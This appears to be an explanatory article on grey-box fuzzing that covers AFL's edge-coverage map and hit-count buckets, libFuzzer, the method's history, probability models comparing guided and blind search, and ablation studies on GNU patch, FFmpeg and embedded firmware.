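# Grey-box fuzzing: what cheap internal feedback achieves without understanding the program

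## What fuzzers do and what instrumentation tells them

Fuzzing is a method of software testing in which a tool, the fuzzer, runs a program, the target, on a very large number of generated inputs and watches for failures. Many of the inputs are malformed so that they reach cases the programmer did not provide for. Security engineers use fuzzing mainly to find faults that an attacker could exploit. Grey-box fuzzing adds information that takes little computation to collect. Small pieces of code inside the target, called instrumentation, record which branches run on each input, and the fuzzer uses this record to choose which inputs to build on next. This requires no understanding of what the branches are for. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, calls grey-box fuzzing the de facto standard in industry. It is therefore a well-documented case for the more general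 question of how much access to the inside of a system achieves when nobody interprets what comes out.

### The fuzzing loop

Most grey-box fuzzers make new inputs by mutating existing ones, called seeds. They start with a collection of seeds, called a corpus. For an image decoder, the corpus might hold a few small picture files. The details below come from American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that Michał Zalewski released in 2013.

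1. Choose a seed. AFL takes seeds in order from a queue, but it usually skips ahead to a favoured subset of small, fast files that together run all the code reached so far.
2. Mutate it. AFL first makes orderly changes: it flips between one and 32 bits at a time, adds and subtracts small integers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest integer. Later it stacks random changes on top of each other and splices two seeds together.
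3. Run the target on the result, under a time limit and a memory limit.
4. Observe what happened: whether the target failed, and what the instrumentation recorded.
5. Keep the new input as a further seed if the record contains something new. Otherwise discard it, and return to the first step.

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, describe the same cycle in a general form that fits nearly every fuzzer. They call the part that decides whether a run has gone wrong the bug oracle. In the simplest case, it checks for a crash. AFL uses the oracle to identify inputs that crash the target, which it saves for a person to examine, and the coverage record to identify inputs that run new code and end normally, which it keeps only to mutate further.

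The fuzzing loop has to run quickly because most mutations find nothing new. In the *Historical Notes* hosted by the AFL++ project, Zalewski argues that instrumentation is not worthwhile if it makes finding a bug ten times more likely but slows each run a hundredfold. To save time, AFL starts the target once, pauses it, and clones the paused process for every input. On fast targets, this alone usually gives a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times.

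### Black-box, grey-box and white-box fuzzing

Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much of the target's internal workings they observe during a run. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, which in practice often means only whether the target failed. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code itself, usually through dynamic symbolic execution, which is systematic but slow. The fuzzer runs the program on an actual input, records the condition at each branch as a formula over the input, and uses a solver to look for an input that would send a chosen branch the other way. A grey-box fuzzer gathers partial information, typically coverage (the set of code elements its inputs have run), without reasoning about what the code means. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the borders are not sharp, because some black-box tools collect a little information about their runs and white-box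 tools often approximate.

A toy program in the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, shows the difference. The program crashes only if its input begins with "HI!", which it checks one character at a time. A black-box fuzzer can't distinguish an input beginning with "H" from one beginning with "Q", since both runs end normally, so it has to get all three characters right at once. A grey-box fuzzer detects a new branch when an input begins with "H", so it keeps that input and mutates it further. A white-box fuzzer could extract the three conditions from the code and solve for an input that satisfies them.

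In LLVM's sample log, which starts from an empty corpus, libFuzzer stored inputs with new coverage at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 and crashed the program soon afterwards. Current versions are also helped by using the values that the target's comparison instructions compare. An older edition of the *libFuzzer* documentation includes a log from a build that recorded only edges, where the last new input before the crash came at run 34,807. These are single runs of different versions, so the gap is only weak evidence of how much the comparison values help, but in both logs the search advanced through partial successes that a black-box fuzzer would have discarded.

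### AFL's coverage map

Compilers divide a program into basic blocks, stretches of code that run from start to finish without a jump. A jump from one block to the next is an edge. AFL records edges because they carry more information than blocks do. For example, the paths A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same five blocks but share only the edge from A to B. Zalewski cared about the order because, in his experience, security faults more often involve an unexpected transition than merely reaching a new block. He gave no measurements to support this.

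His design paper, which survives as AFL++'s *Technical Details* under a warning that it is rather outdated, sets out the mechanism. At compile time AFL gives every block a random number as its identifier. Each time the target enters a block, the inserted code does the equivalent of this:

```
index      = current_id XOR previous
map[index] = map[index] + 1
previous   = current_id, shifted right by one bit
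```

XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The result is a position in the coverage map, a 64 kB table of one-byte counters in memory that the target and the fuzzer share.

Without the shift in the last line, the scheme would lose information. If block A has the identifier 1100 and block B has 1010, the edges A→B and B→A would both land on position 0110, because XOR gives the same answer in either order. Any block that jumps back to itself would land on 0000. With the shift, A→B lands on 1100, B→A on 1001, A→A on 1010 and B→B on 1111.

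The map is approximate by design. Two unrelated edges can share a position, and the fuzzer then cannot distinguish them. Zalewski estimated that this affects about 0.75% of edges in a program with 1,000 branches, 7% with 10,000 and 30% with 50,000. He accepted these collisions because a map this small fits in the processor's cache and takes only microseconds to analyse. A one-byte counter also wraps to zero after 255. Zalewski accepted this because it is fairly unlikely and local in its effect, and Intel processors have no simple instruction to hold a counter at its maximum. In 2017, according to Fioraldi and colleagues, AFL switched to coverage instrumentation that the compiler supplies for programs built from source, but kept the counters and everything that follows from them.

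After each run, AFL sorts every counter into one of eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. AFL ignores a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47, because its counter stays in the same bucket, but counts a block that runs twice instead of once as a discovery, because its counter moves to another bucket. AFL uses eight buckets partly because eight flags fit into one byte, which lets it compare a whole run with everything it has seen before in a short loop of bitwise operations.

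AFL records every edge and bucket that earlier runs have produced. It adds an input to the corpus, without replacing older ones, if running it produces a new edge or a known edge in a bucket not yet recorded for that edge. Fioraldi and colleagues classify this as novelty search, since it keeps whatever is new and does not rank inputs by how much code they cover.

### Three paths through one program

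Zalewski illustrated the rule with three paths through a program of five blocks. The counts below follow from the paths.

| Edge | A‑B‑C‑D‑E | A‑B‑C‑A‑E | A‑B‑C‑A‑B‑C‑A‑B‑C‑D‑E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B→C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C→D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D→E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C→A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A→E | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The record starts empty, so AFL keeps the input that produces the first path. The next path, A-B-C-A-E, adds two new edges, C→A and A→E, so AFL keeps that input too. The long path looks very different from both, but each of its edges has already occurred in one of the shorter paths, so it is not new if only edges count. Zalewski used it to show what AFL ignores.

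His example leaves out the buckets. Under the full rule, AFL would keep the long path too, because A→B and B→C have now run three times and C→A twice, and the record holds only the bucket for a count of one. AFL would also keep an input that goes round the A-B-C loop four times, and then one that goes round five times, because each puts some edge into a new bucket. Six passes give counts of 6, 6 and 5, all in the 4–7 bucket that earlier runs have filled, so AFL discards that input. An edge next reaches a new bucket at eight passes.

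This coarseness keeps the corpus manageable. A program with loops has a practically unlimited number of distinct paths, and a fuzzer that stored one input for each would collect too many to work through. According to Zalewski, the queue for most targets grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. Only 10–30% of these were kept because they reached a new edge, and the rest because of their hit counts. Later experiments tested whether tracking hit counts is worthwhile.

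### How libFuzzer differs

AFL runs the target as a separate program, whereas libFuzzer links itself into the code under test and calls one function repeatedly within a single process. It gets coverage data from SanitizerCoverage, LLVM's built-in compiler instrumentation. According to the older edition of LLVM's documentation, running in one process can be much faster because it avoids the start-up time for each input, but it is also more restrictive and more fragile. The function must accept any input, including an empty or a huge one, and must never exit. Ideally it also leaves global state unchanged, because those changes persist when the next input runs. Like AFL, libFuzzer mutates inputs from a corpus and saves those that produce new coverage. According to the current documentation, its original developers have moved on to another engine, Centipede, and libFuzzer now receives little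 beyond bug fixes.

### From line noise to AFL

The word "fuzz" goes back to a course project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. The idea came from a stormy night when rain disturbed a dial-up line and the stray characters crashed ordinary UNIX programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989, published 1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So fed streams of random characters to 88 utilities on several versions of UNIX. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the system. This was blind fuzzing, in which nothing from one run influences the next.

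Coverage was first used to choose seeds. In 2007 Tavis Ormandy measured which blocks of the program ran on each file in a large collection, chose a good subset of the files, and fuzzed that subset blindly. Zalewski named this work, known as corpus distillation, as AFL's main inspiration. The method did well, but according to AFL's documentation it requires a large collection of good files to begin with.

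Fuzzers that used feedback during the search appeared the same year. In *Revolutionizing the Field of Grey-box Attack Surface Testing with Evolutionary Fuzzing*, DeMott, Enbody and Punch (2007) used run-time coverage as the fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm, and they already called the approach grey-box fuzzing. In *Automated Vulnerability Analysis*, Sparks, Embleton and colleagues used the target's control flow to guide a genetic algorithm. They worked from the binary, without source code, and reported better results than random black-box fuzzing on a Windows server program. According to Zalewski, DeMott's fuzzer tried to find a single input with the greatest possible coverage, and AFL's method of keeping every input that produced new coverage worked better.

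Zalewski wrote an earlier fuzzer, bunny-the-fuzzer, in 2007, and its failure shaped AFL. Bunny used a similar evolutionary loop but also tried to work out how particular input bits related to the program's internal state. This made the tool brittle, every other target needed an adjustment or two, and the results were not much better than brute force, so he dropped it. Coverage feedback was not a new idea when AFL appeared in 2013, as Fioraldi and colleagues note. They credit AFL with being easy to use and with an effective evolutionary algorithm built on that feedback. Zalewski stopped maintaining AFL in 2017. Its home page now directs readers to AFL++, a community version with many additions. LibAFL, a library for building fuzzers, uses the same principle.

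### What "without comprehension" means

After a run, the fuzzer receives a table of small numbers. An entry might mean that the target checked a file header or that it copied memory, and the table does not distinguish the two. In AFL's original scheme, an entry's position depends on randomly drawn identifiers. The fuzzer also has no model of the program's purpose. AFL does infer a little from the numbers. If changes to some region of a file never alter the coverage, it may skip that region for the rest of the orderly mutations. If changes to any of several neighbouring bytes have the same effect, it treats those bytes as a probable keyword. Both inferences rest on correlations between bytes and counters, which do not reveal what the keyword is for.

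In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and used it to fuzz a program that expects JPEG images. The program rejected that file at its first two bytes, but AFL produced others that it accepted as valid JPEGs, as Gutmann (2016) recounts, though not necessarily pictures of anything. No one had described the JPEG format to AFL, which recovered parts of it by trial and error. The format was in a sense already present in the program, because its programmers had written a separate branch for each case they wanted to treat differently.

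People still do much of the work, and some of it requires understanding the program. They have to choose the entry point, which for libFuzzer means writing the function that passes the generated bytes to the code under test. LLVM advises keeping this function narrow and writing a separate one for each data format. People may also need to make a special build, as LLVM recommends, that switches off features that hinder fuzzing. For example, PNG images carry checksums that almost any mutation breaks, and the XML library libxml uses random numbers inside one of its data structures, so the same input can take different paths on different runs. Seeds are optional, as the "hello" experiment shows, but the search is less efficient without them when the target expects complex, structured input.

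People also define what counts as a failure, and coverage plays no part in that definition. Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and they made no claim about whether its output was correct. Sanitizers widen the definition by stopping the target at certain faults that would otherwise be silent, but people still decide what each sanitizer treats as an error. A fuzzer that relied only on crashes, hangs and sanitizers could run every branch of an image decoder that turned all its pictures upside down and report no fault.

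## What theory predicts about search with and without feedback

For a small enough program, elementary probability gives the exact size of the advantage that feedback brings. In a talk on the efficiency of fuzzing, Böhme (2023) used a program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". It checks one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch:

```
if (s[0] == 'b')
  if (s[1] == 'a')
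    if (s[2] == 'd')
      if (s[3] == '!')
        abort();
```

### One character at a time

A character can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible four-character inputs. A black-box fuzzer that draws all four characters at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of finding the crash on each run. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, which is about 4.3 billion for this fuzzer.

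Now suppose a grey-box fuzzer starts from a seed with no correct character, and each mutation picks one of the four positions at random and writes a random value there. A mutation puts "b" in the first position with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. The resulting input runs a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. A mutation of that seed puts "a" in the second position with the same probability. If the fuzzer always mutates its newest seed, finding all four characters takes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs on average.

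A fuzzer that picks seeds uniformly from its corpus wastes some runs on old seeds, because only the newest is one mutation away from the next branch. For example, writing "a" into the second position of the original seed reaches no new branch, because the program stops at the first character. The first step takes 1,024 runs on average, the second takes 2,048 because there are now two seeds to choose from, and the last two take 3,072 and 4,096, for a total of 10,240.

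Without feedback, the chances of getting each character right multiply. With feedback, the fuzzer makes one step at a time and the waits add up instead. For a string of L characters, the blind fuzzer needs 256^L runs on average, whereas the fuzzer that always mutates its newest seed needs 256 × L². The difference grows quickly with length:

| Method | Expected runs, 4 characters | Expected runs, 8 characters |
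|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, no feedback | 4.3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Feedback, seeds chosen uniformly | 10,240 | 73,728 |
| Feedback, newest seed always chosen | 4,096 | 16,384 |

Böhme reports that his machine generated 4 billion random inputs in 6.3 seconds, while the guided search with uniform seed choice took 150 microseconds. By these figures, the guided search tried roughly a tenth as many inputs per second but finished about 40,000 times sooner.

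A good starting seed can replace the feedback. Böhme pointed out that a black-box fuzzer that mutates one character at a time needs only about 1,000 runs if it starts from "bad?", which has just one wrong character. The same fuzzer would never succeed from a seed with all four characters wrong, because it can't correct them in a single change and it discards partly correct inputs. Feedback lets the fuzzer keep those inputs and build a good seed from them.

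The nesting of the checks also matters. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of university course notes, uses a variant with 16 paths, in which the program checks all four characters regardless, counts the matches, and crashes if there are four. A fuzzer that compares whole paths, as the simplified algorithm in the notes does, keeps every new combination of correct characters, but one that records only edges may discard some of them. Once it has kept one input with only the "b" right and another with only the "a" right, an input with both adds nothing new because, as with the long path in Zalewski's example, all its edges have been seen before. In the worst case, the corpus ends up with four seeds that have one correct character each, and the fuzzer gets stuck because one-character mutations cannot produce anything it would keep. AFL can still make progress because it also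 stacks several changes and splices seeds together.

### Four characters at once

A programmer could also treat the four characters as a single 32-bit integer and compare it with "bad!" in one operation. The program would behave as before on every input, but it would have only two paths, one for "bad!" and one for everything else. An input with three correct characters would produce the same coverage as an input with none, so the fuzzer would add nothing to its corpus until it found the crash.

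One-character mutations of a seed with all four characters wrong can't solve this version. If the fuzzer redraws all four characters on each run, it needs 4.3 billion runs on average, the same as the black-box fuzzer. The instrumentation provides no useful feedback here, and if it doubles the time per run, the search takes twice as long as it would without it.

Checksums and other multi-byte comparisons create this problem in real programs. SWEN90006 lists two workarounds that people have used to find real vulnerabilities. One removes the check, and the other rewrites it to compare one byte at a time, which some fuzzers now do automatically. Since the two versions of "bad!" do the same thing, how much coverage helps here depends entirely on how the programmer or the compiler implemented the check.

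### Information per run against runs per second

A fuzzer that makes r runs per second, each with probability p of finding something new, makes r × p discoveries per second on average. Feedback lowers r, so it helps only if it raises p by a larger factor, which was Zalewski's point about slow instrumentation. In the nested "bad!" program with uniform seed choice, feedback cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 420,000, so the search would still finish sooner if instrumentation slowed each run by almost that factor. In the version with one comparison, feedback doesn't reduce the number of runs, so any slowdown makes the search take longer.

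Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, study this trade-off in the extreme case where the slower method never wastes a test. They divide a program's inputs into k classes. The inputs in a class either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. Random testing draws inputs uniformly and takes one unit of time per test, but it often hits classes it has already tried. Their ideal systematic method takes c units per test because it must analyse the program, but it tests each class exactly once, in random order.

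If the classes are equally large and z of them contain an error, the expected number of errors found after n units of time is:

```
random:      z × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^n)
systematic:  z × n / (c × k)
```

The second formula holds until the systematic method has tested every class. Setting the two equal gives the highest cost at which the systematic method still keeps up:

```
c = n / (k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^n))
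```

In Böhme and Paul's example, 15 of 1,000 classes contain errors, and the systematic method takes twice as long per test as random testing. After 800 units of time, the systematic method has found 6 errors on average and random testing has found 8.2. They draw level at 1,600 units with 12 errors each, and after that the systematic method leads. The number of errors, z, cancels out of the comparison, so it doesn't affect when the two methods draw level.

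The formula also shows that the allowed slowdown grows with the time available. With 1,000 classes and 100 units of time, the systematic method can be only 5% slower, because few random tests have repeated a class by then. With 10,000 units, it can be ten times slower.

Equal classes are a favourable case for random testing. Böhme and Paul also simulated a program in which a few classes were huge and most covered less than a millionth of the input space. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still match it. The classes in the "bad!" program are even more unequal. It has five paths, so a white-box fuzzer that tries them in random order needs three inputs on average. But on Böhme's machine it must produce all three in under 6.3 seconds to beat blind guessing, and in under 150 microseconds to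 beat the grey-box fuzzer, which solves no constraints.

Böhme and Paul also derived a bound for a different goal, showing that a program works for a given share x of its inputs. The systematic method is less efficient than random testing if each of its tests takes more than about 1/(ex − ex²) times as long as a random one, where e is 2.718. This factor is 4.1 for 90% of inputs and 37 for 99%. The systematic method can lose well below the bound, and in the simulations for 99% it was already less efficient at a factor of 7. Because the bound does not depend on the program, the conference version, *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), concludes that if the analysis takes longer on larger programs, random testing is generally more efficient beyond some program size.

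Neither method in this model is a grey-box fuzzer, and the systematic one is an idealisation. Nobody knows the true classes in advance, so real analysis tools test some classes repeatedly and miss others. They therefore have to be faster than the formulas suggest to beat random testing. Böhme and Paul also use the model to propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones once the expected wait for the next discovery exceeds c. With equal classes and c = 2, the switch comes when random testing has found half of them. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both.

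### The cost of the next bug

One way to fuzz faster is to buy more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how much this helps, using more than four CPU years of runs on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran libFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's platform for continuous fuzzing, and on each of the 25 programs in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, which all contain a known vulnerability. They ran AFL on six more programs, five for 96 hours each and libxml2 for 90 days.

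They simulated extra machines by dividing the time of each discovery in an ordinary run by the number of machines, so a six-hour run on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that every machine can use every seed another one finds, immediately and without overhead.

On this basis, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries within a fixed time. A straight-line fit of discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 98% of the variation for the OSS-Fuzz programs and at least 97% for vulnerabilities in the test suite. The AFL results were less regular. For three of the six programs, the number of new seeds grew more slowly than the rule predicts. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the map in 45 minutes than eight did.

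Böhme and Falk illustrate the rule with a hypothetical case. Suppose Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million for a month, and finds five more. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

Finding the same bugs again takes much less time with more machines. With 512 machines, libFuzzer took under a minute to reach the 166 crashing runs that had taken one machine almost six hours. This second result adds little evidence of its own, because dividing every time by 512 guarantees it. The first result does tell us something about the data, because the method doesn't force discoveries to spread evenly over the logarithm of time.

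Their explanation treats each bug or branch as a species that a random input hits with a fixed probability pᵢ. After n inputs, the expected number of species found is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all species. For one rare species, doubling the machines doubles n and roughly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance reaches about 63% and there is little left to gain. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines, the chance of finding each species therefore looks like a step that stays near zero, rises over a short range, and then stays near one.

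The total depends on where these steps lie. If there are as many bugs with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million, and the same holds for every other halving of probability, each doubling brings the same number of bugs within reach. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 species spread this way over 32 doublings, or about 31 new species per doubling, and got a nearly straight line.

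The rule fails if all the bugs are equally hard to find or if only one is left. Böhme and Falk infer from their straight lines that real bugs follow the skewed pattern, then use that pattern to explain the lines. The data are therefore consistent with the model but do not test it independently, and Böhme and Falk say that their simulation proves nothing.

### Odds that change during the search

The species model assumes fixed probabilities, which suits a black-box fuzzer. In a grey-box fuzzer, the probabilities change whenever it keeps a seed. At the start of the "bad!" search, no single mutation can reach the crash. Once the fuzzer has kept an input that begins with "bad", one in 1,024 mutations of that seed reaches it. Böhme and Falk's measurements come from grey-box fuzzers, but their probability analysis leaves out this change. Their AFL runs on libxml2 may show its effect. Coverage rose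 along one straight line, then jumped and climbed more steeply, and the 90-day runs showed two separate straight phases. A seed that opened a new region of code could produce such a jump, though they did not identify the cause.

Cornelius Aschermann raised a related objection when Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter for comments. He argued that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed, because better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agree that progress will come from smarter fuzzers. They also recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to reach the same coverage or find the same bugs. If each doubling of effort adds only a few discoveries, a fuzzer that is twice as efficient as another will look only slightly better when both run for 24 hours.

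The calculation also depends on the assumption that fuzzers can share a corpus without overhead. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 grey-box fuzzers in parallel, each with its own corpus. These scaled hardly better than 32 black-box fuzzers, but did far better when they shared one corpus. Sharing uses resources on a real cluster, so the calculation gives a lower limit on the resources needed to find each new bug.

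The "bad!" calculation also overstates the benefit of feedback because the input is tiny and the corpus never holds more than four seeds before the crash. Suppose the same four nested checks apply to the first four bytes of a 1,000-byte file, and the corpus already holds 1,000 other seeds that have none of those bytes right. A mutation then makes a given correction once in 256,000 tries. After the first step, choosing seeds uniformly also picks the one useful seed only about once in 1,000 runs. The expected total rises from 10,240 to about 770 million runs, while random files still need 4.3 billion. The advantage shrinks from a factor of 420,000 to less than 6, and instrumentation that slowed each run sixfold would cancel it.

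Always picking the newest seed would bring the total back down to about a million. But on a real program the newest seed is often a dead end, and the fuzzer can't identify in advance which seed is one step from a bug. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, approaches this choice with a probability model that favours seeds on rarely run paths. The size of feedback's advantage on real software depends on how many checks give partial credit and how many seeds share the mutations, and neither number follows from theory.

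## Experiments that switch the feedback off

Theory does not establish how much coverage feedback helps on real software, so researchers have measured it with ablations, experiments that remove one component and leave the rest unchanged. They run a fuzzer on the same target with and without the coverage record.

### GNU patch, from a text file and from a valid diff

Zalewski ran two such tests on GNU patch, which applies a list of changes, called a diff, to a file. He reports the results in his design paper, which is in the AFL++ documentation. In the first test, the only seed was a dummy text file. Each session made a single pass over AFL's queue of seeds. Guided sessions took longer because their queues grew, so he also let a blind session loop for a comparable number of runs.

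| What guided the search | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Input with the highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Seed file alone) | 156 | 163 | – |
| Nothing, one round | 182 | 205 | First 2 bytes of an RCS diff |
| Nothing, longer session | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of a context diff |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 | Almost valid RCS diff |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | Context diff with one chunk |
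| New edges and hit counts (full AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | Context diff with four chunks |

RCS and context diffs are two of the formats that patch accepts. The seed alone covered 163 edges, so the longer blind session added 102 and AFL added 2,434, about 24 times as many. The last column suggests that AFL added more because it kept its partial successes. It eventually assembled a diff with four chunks of changes. The blind session produced the first four bytes of a context diff but did not keep that input, so it could not extend it.

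For the second test, Zalewski removed AFL's random mutations and left only the simple sequential ones. These can't change the length of a file, so he started from a valid diff in a third format, the unified diff.

| What guided the search | Blocks reached | Edges reached | "Unique" crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Seed file alone) | 624 | 717 | – |
| Nothing | 1,101 | 1,409 | 0 |
| New blocks | 1,255 | 1,649 | 0 |
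| New edges | 1,259 | 1,734 | 0 |
| New edges and hit counts (full AFL) | 1,452 | 2,040 | 1 |

In this test the blind session added 692 edges and AFL added 1,323, just under twice as many. The valid diff had already taken the blind fuzzer past the checks that stopped it in the first test. Zalewski also changed the mutations, so the tests can't separate their effect from the seed's. The mutations probably mattered, since AFL reached more edges from the text file with all its mutations than from the valid diff with only the sequential ones.

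Zalewski gives one figure for each setting and does not report how much it varies between sessions. The gap between 265 and 2,597 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between one crash and none could easily be. Both tests also measure edges, which AFL selects for, so they show that feedback helps AFL reach more edges but not whether it helps find more faults.

Zalewski adds that in his tests, evolving a single best input, as DeMott's fuzzer did, was not substantially better than blind fuzzing, though he gives no figures. If he is right, measuring coverage helps little unless the fuzzer also keeps many different inputs.

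### FFmpeg, where the order reversed

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Seventeen of the papers did not give the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues inferred that each used only one. A single run can mislead badly. Under one configuration on FFmpeg, a program that converts audio and video, AFL's best run produced about 550 crashes, while the median was 382.5.

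Their own experiments took more than 50,000 hours of processor time. Each run lasted 24 hours, and they usually made at least 30 runs per configuration. They compared configurations with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of results tends to be larger than another without assuming a particular distribution. They mostly compared AFL with AFLFast, a variant that divides mutations among seeds differently, but on FFmpeg they also ran AFL with coverage tracking switched off.

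| Seed | Median "unique" crashes, AFL | Median "unique" crashes, AFL without coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 382.5 | 0 |
| One valid generated video | 102 | 5,000 |

They made the video with FFmpeg's own tools, from 48 random frames and 12 seconds of audio. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for the empty file and p < 10⁻¹¹ for the video). The blind version also produced significantly more crashes when they gave both versions three generated videos in different formats.

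AFL calls a crash "unique" if its run takes an edge that no earlier crashing run took, or misses an edge that all of them took. It can therefore count the same bug many times if the program can reach that bug by different routes. To measure this overcounting, Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL and AFLFast had found in cxxfilt, a tool that turns the encoded names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones. They built 812 successive versions of cxxfilt and ran every input on every version to find which change stopped each input from crashing the program. They also counted a sanitizer report as a crash, so that they would not mistake a change that merely hid a bug for a fix.

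Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the crashing inputs. One fix accounted for 31,103 of them and another for only two. The number of crashes in a run was at best weakly related to the number of bugs. A fuzzer could therefore produce thousands more crashing inputs than another without finding any more bugs, or produce just one more that revealed a bug the other had missed.

The FFmpeg result with the empty seed is therefore more trustworthy than the one with the valid video. With the empty seed, the typical blind run produced no crashes and so found no crashing bugs, while the typical AFL run found at least one. With the valid video, both versions found at least one bug, and we can't tell from the crash counts, 5,000 against 102, which found more. Klees and colleagues point out that differences between seeds might shrink if they counted bugs instead of crashes.

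The blind version's figure of 5,000 may also not be comparable with AFL's. AFL needs the coverage record to decide whether a crash is unique, but the blind version had tracking switched off, and the description of the set-up does not explain how its crashes were sorted. Its figure may include every crash, while AFL's includes only unique ones. A median of exactly 5,000 also suggests that something capped the count.

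The experiment shows that the choice of seed can reverse the ranking by crash count, but not why. The valid video may have been only a few changes away from a crash, as "bad?" was in Böhme's example, so that mutating it repeatedly found crashes while AFL spread its effort over a growing corpus. The blind version may also have run more inputs in 24 hours because it did not record coverage. Or the way crashes were counted may have produced much of the gap. Counting fixes instead of crashes, and reporting how many inputs each version ran, would help to separate these explanations.

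AFL found fewer crashes starting from the generated video than from an empty file. When Klees and colleagues started it from a single real video from FFmpeg's sample collection, it found fewer than five. A seed's validity is evidently not enough to predict how well a fuzzer will do with it.

### Planted bugs and known vulnerabilities in embedded systems

*FuzzBox* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) compared guided and blind fuzzing on embedded software. The tool runs the system in an emulator, which can record coverage without changing the software. Both set-ups used the same seeds and code for mutating inputs. Both also recorded coverage, but only the guided set-up used it to direct the search.

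The experiment used three small libraries that parse JSON data, email addresses and mathematical expressions. Each library had two versions, with one bug planted in each. In the "easy" version, the bug was on a path that ordinary inputs often follow, and in the "hard" version it was deeper in the program. The last column below shows the number of inputs the blind fuzzer tried divided by the number the guided one tried.

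| Target | Inputs tried with feedback | Inputs tried without feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, easy | 95,481 | 397,629 | 4.2 |
| JSON, hard | 53,100 | 71,173 | 1.3 |
| Email addresses, easy | 2,817 | over 200,000, not found | at least 71 |
| Email addresses, hard | 16,960 | 54,963 | 3.2 |
| Expressions, easy | 5,028 | 339 | 0.07 |
| Expressions, hard | 209,312 | over 300,000, not found | at least 1.4 |

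Blind fuzzing beat guided fuzzing once, on the easy version of the expression parser. The seed was "help(" and the input that crashed the program was "help", so deleting one character was enough. The blind fuzzer found the bug in 6 seconds and the guided one took almost 17 minutes. Cesarano and Natella did not test why, but they attribute the result to the guided fuzzer's focus on more complex combinations of mutations, which suits deep bugs but is excessive for simple ones.

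The labels "easy" and "hard" predict the results poorly. The blind fuzzer missed the easy bug in the email library but found the hard one. The seeds differed between the two versions, so the distance from the seed to the bug may have mattered more than the bug's depth in the program.

Coverage also predicted the results imperfectly. The guided fuzzer had reached 2,520 edges when it found the hard bug in the email library. In the same time, the blind fuzzer had reached 2,559 edges without finding the bug. Across all six versions, the guided fuzzer had reached 57% more edges than the blind one, on average, by the time either of them first found the bug.

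Cesarano and Natella made one bug-finding run per version with each set-up, reasoning that the same seed always produces the same sequence of mutations. A fixed sequence can still be lucky, so a ratio of 1.3 is weak evidence. Their timings are also hard to interpret. In a separate speed test, the guided set-up ran about twice as many inputs per second as the blind one, which had to wait for replies from the target to detect a crash. But in the bug-finding runs on the easy JSON version, the blind set-up tried about 80 inputs per second and the guided one 43. The number of inputs tried is therefore a better basis for comparison than the time.

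The guided and blind fuzzers also searched the firmware of two routers and a camera for known vulnerabilities. To find the three flaws, the guided fuzzer needed 25, 114 and 13 inputs, and the blind one needed 39, 145 and 13. The gaps are small because the seeds were recorded requests that already used the vulnerable function, and the user told the fuzzer which field to change. For two of the flaws, an overlong value in that field was enough to overflow a buffer.

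### Fuzzers that already produce well-formed inputs

People can also supply the input format by writing a generator, a function that builds a well-formed input from a series of random choices. A generator for XML might choose a tag's name, then whether to put text inside the tag, then how long that text should be. Much of the advantage of feedback in the GNU patch test came from discovering a file format, so feedback might matter less once a generator provides the format.

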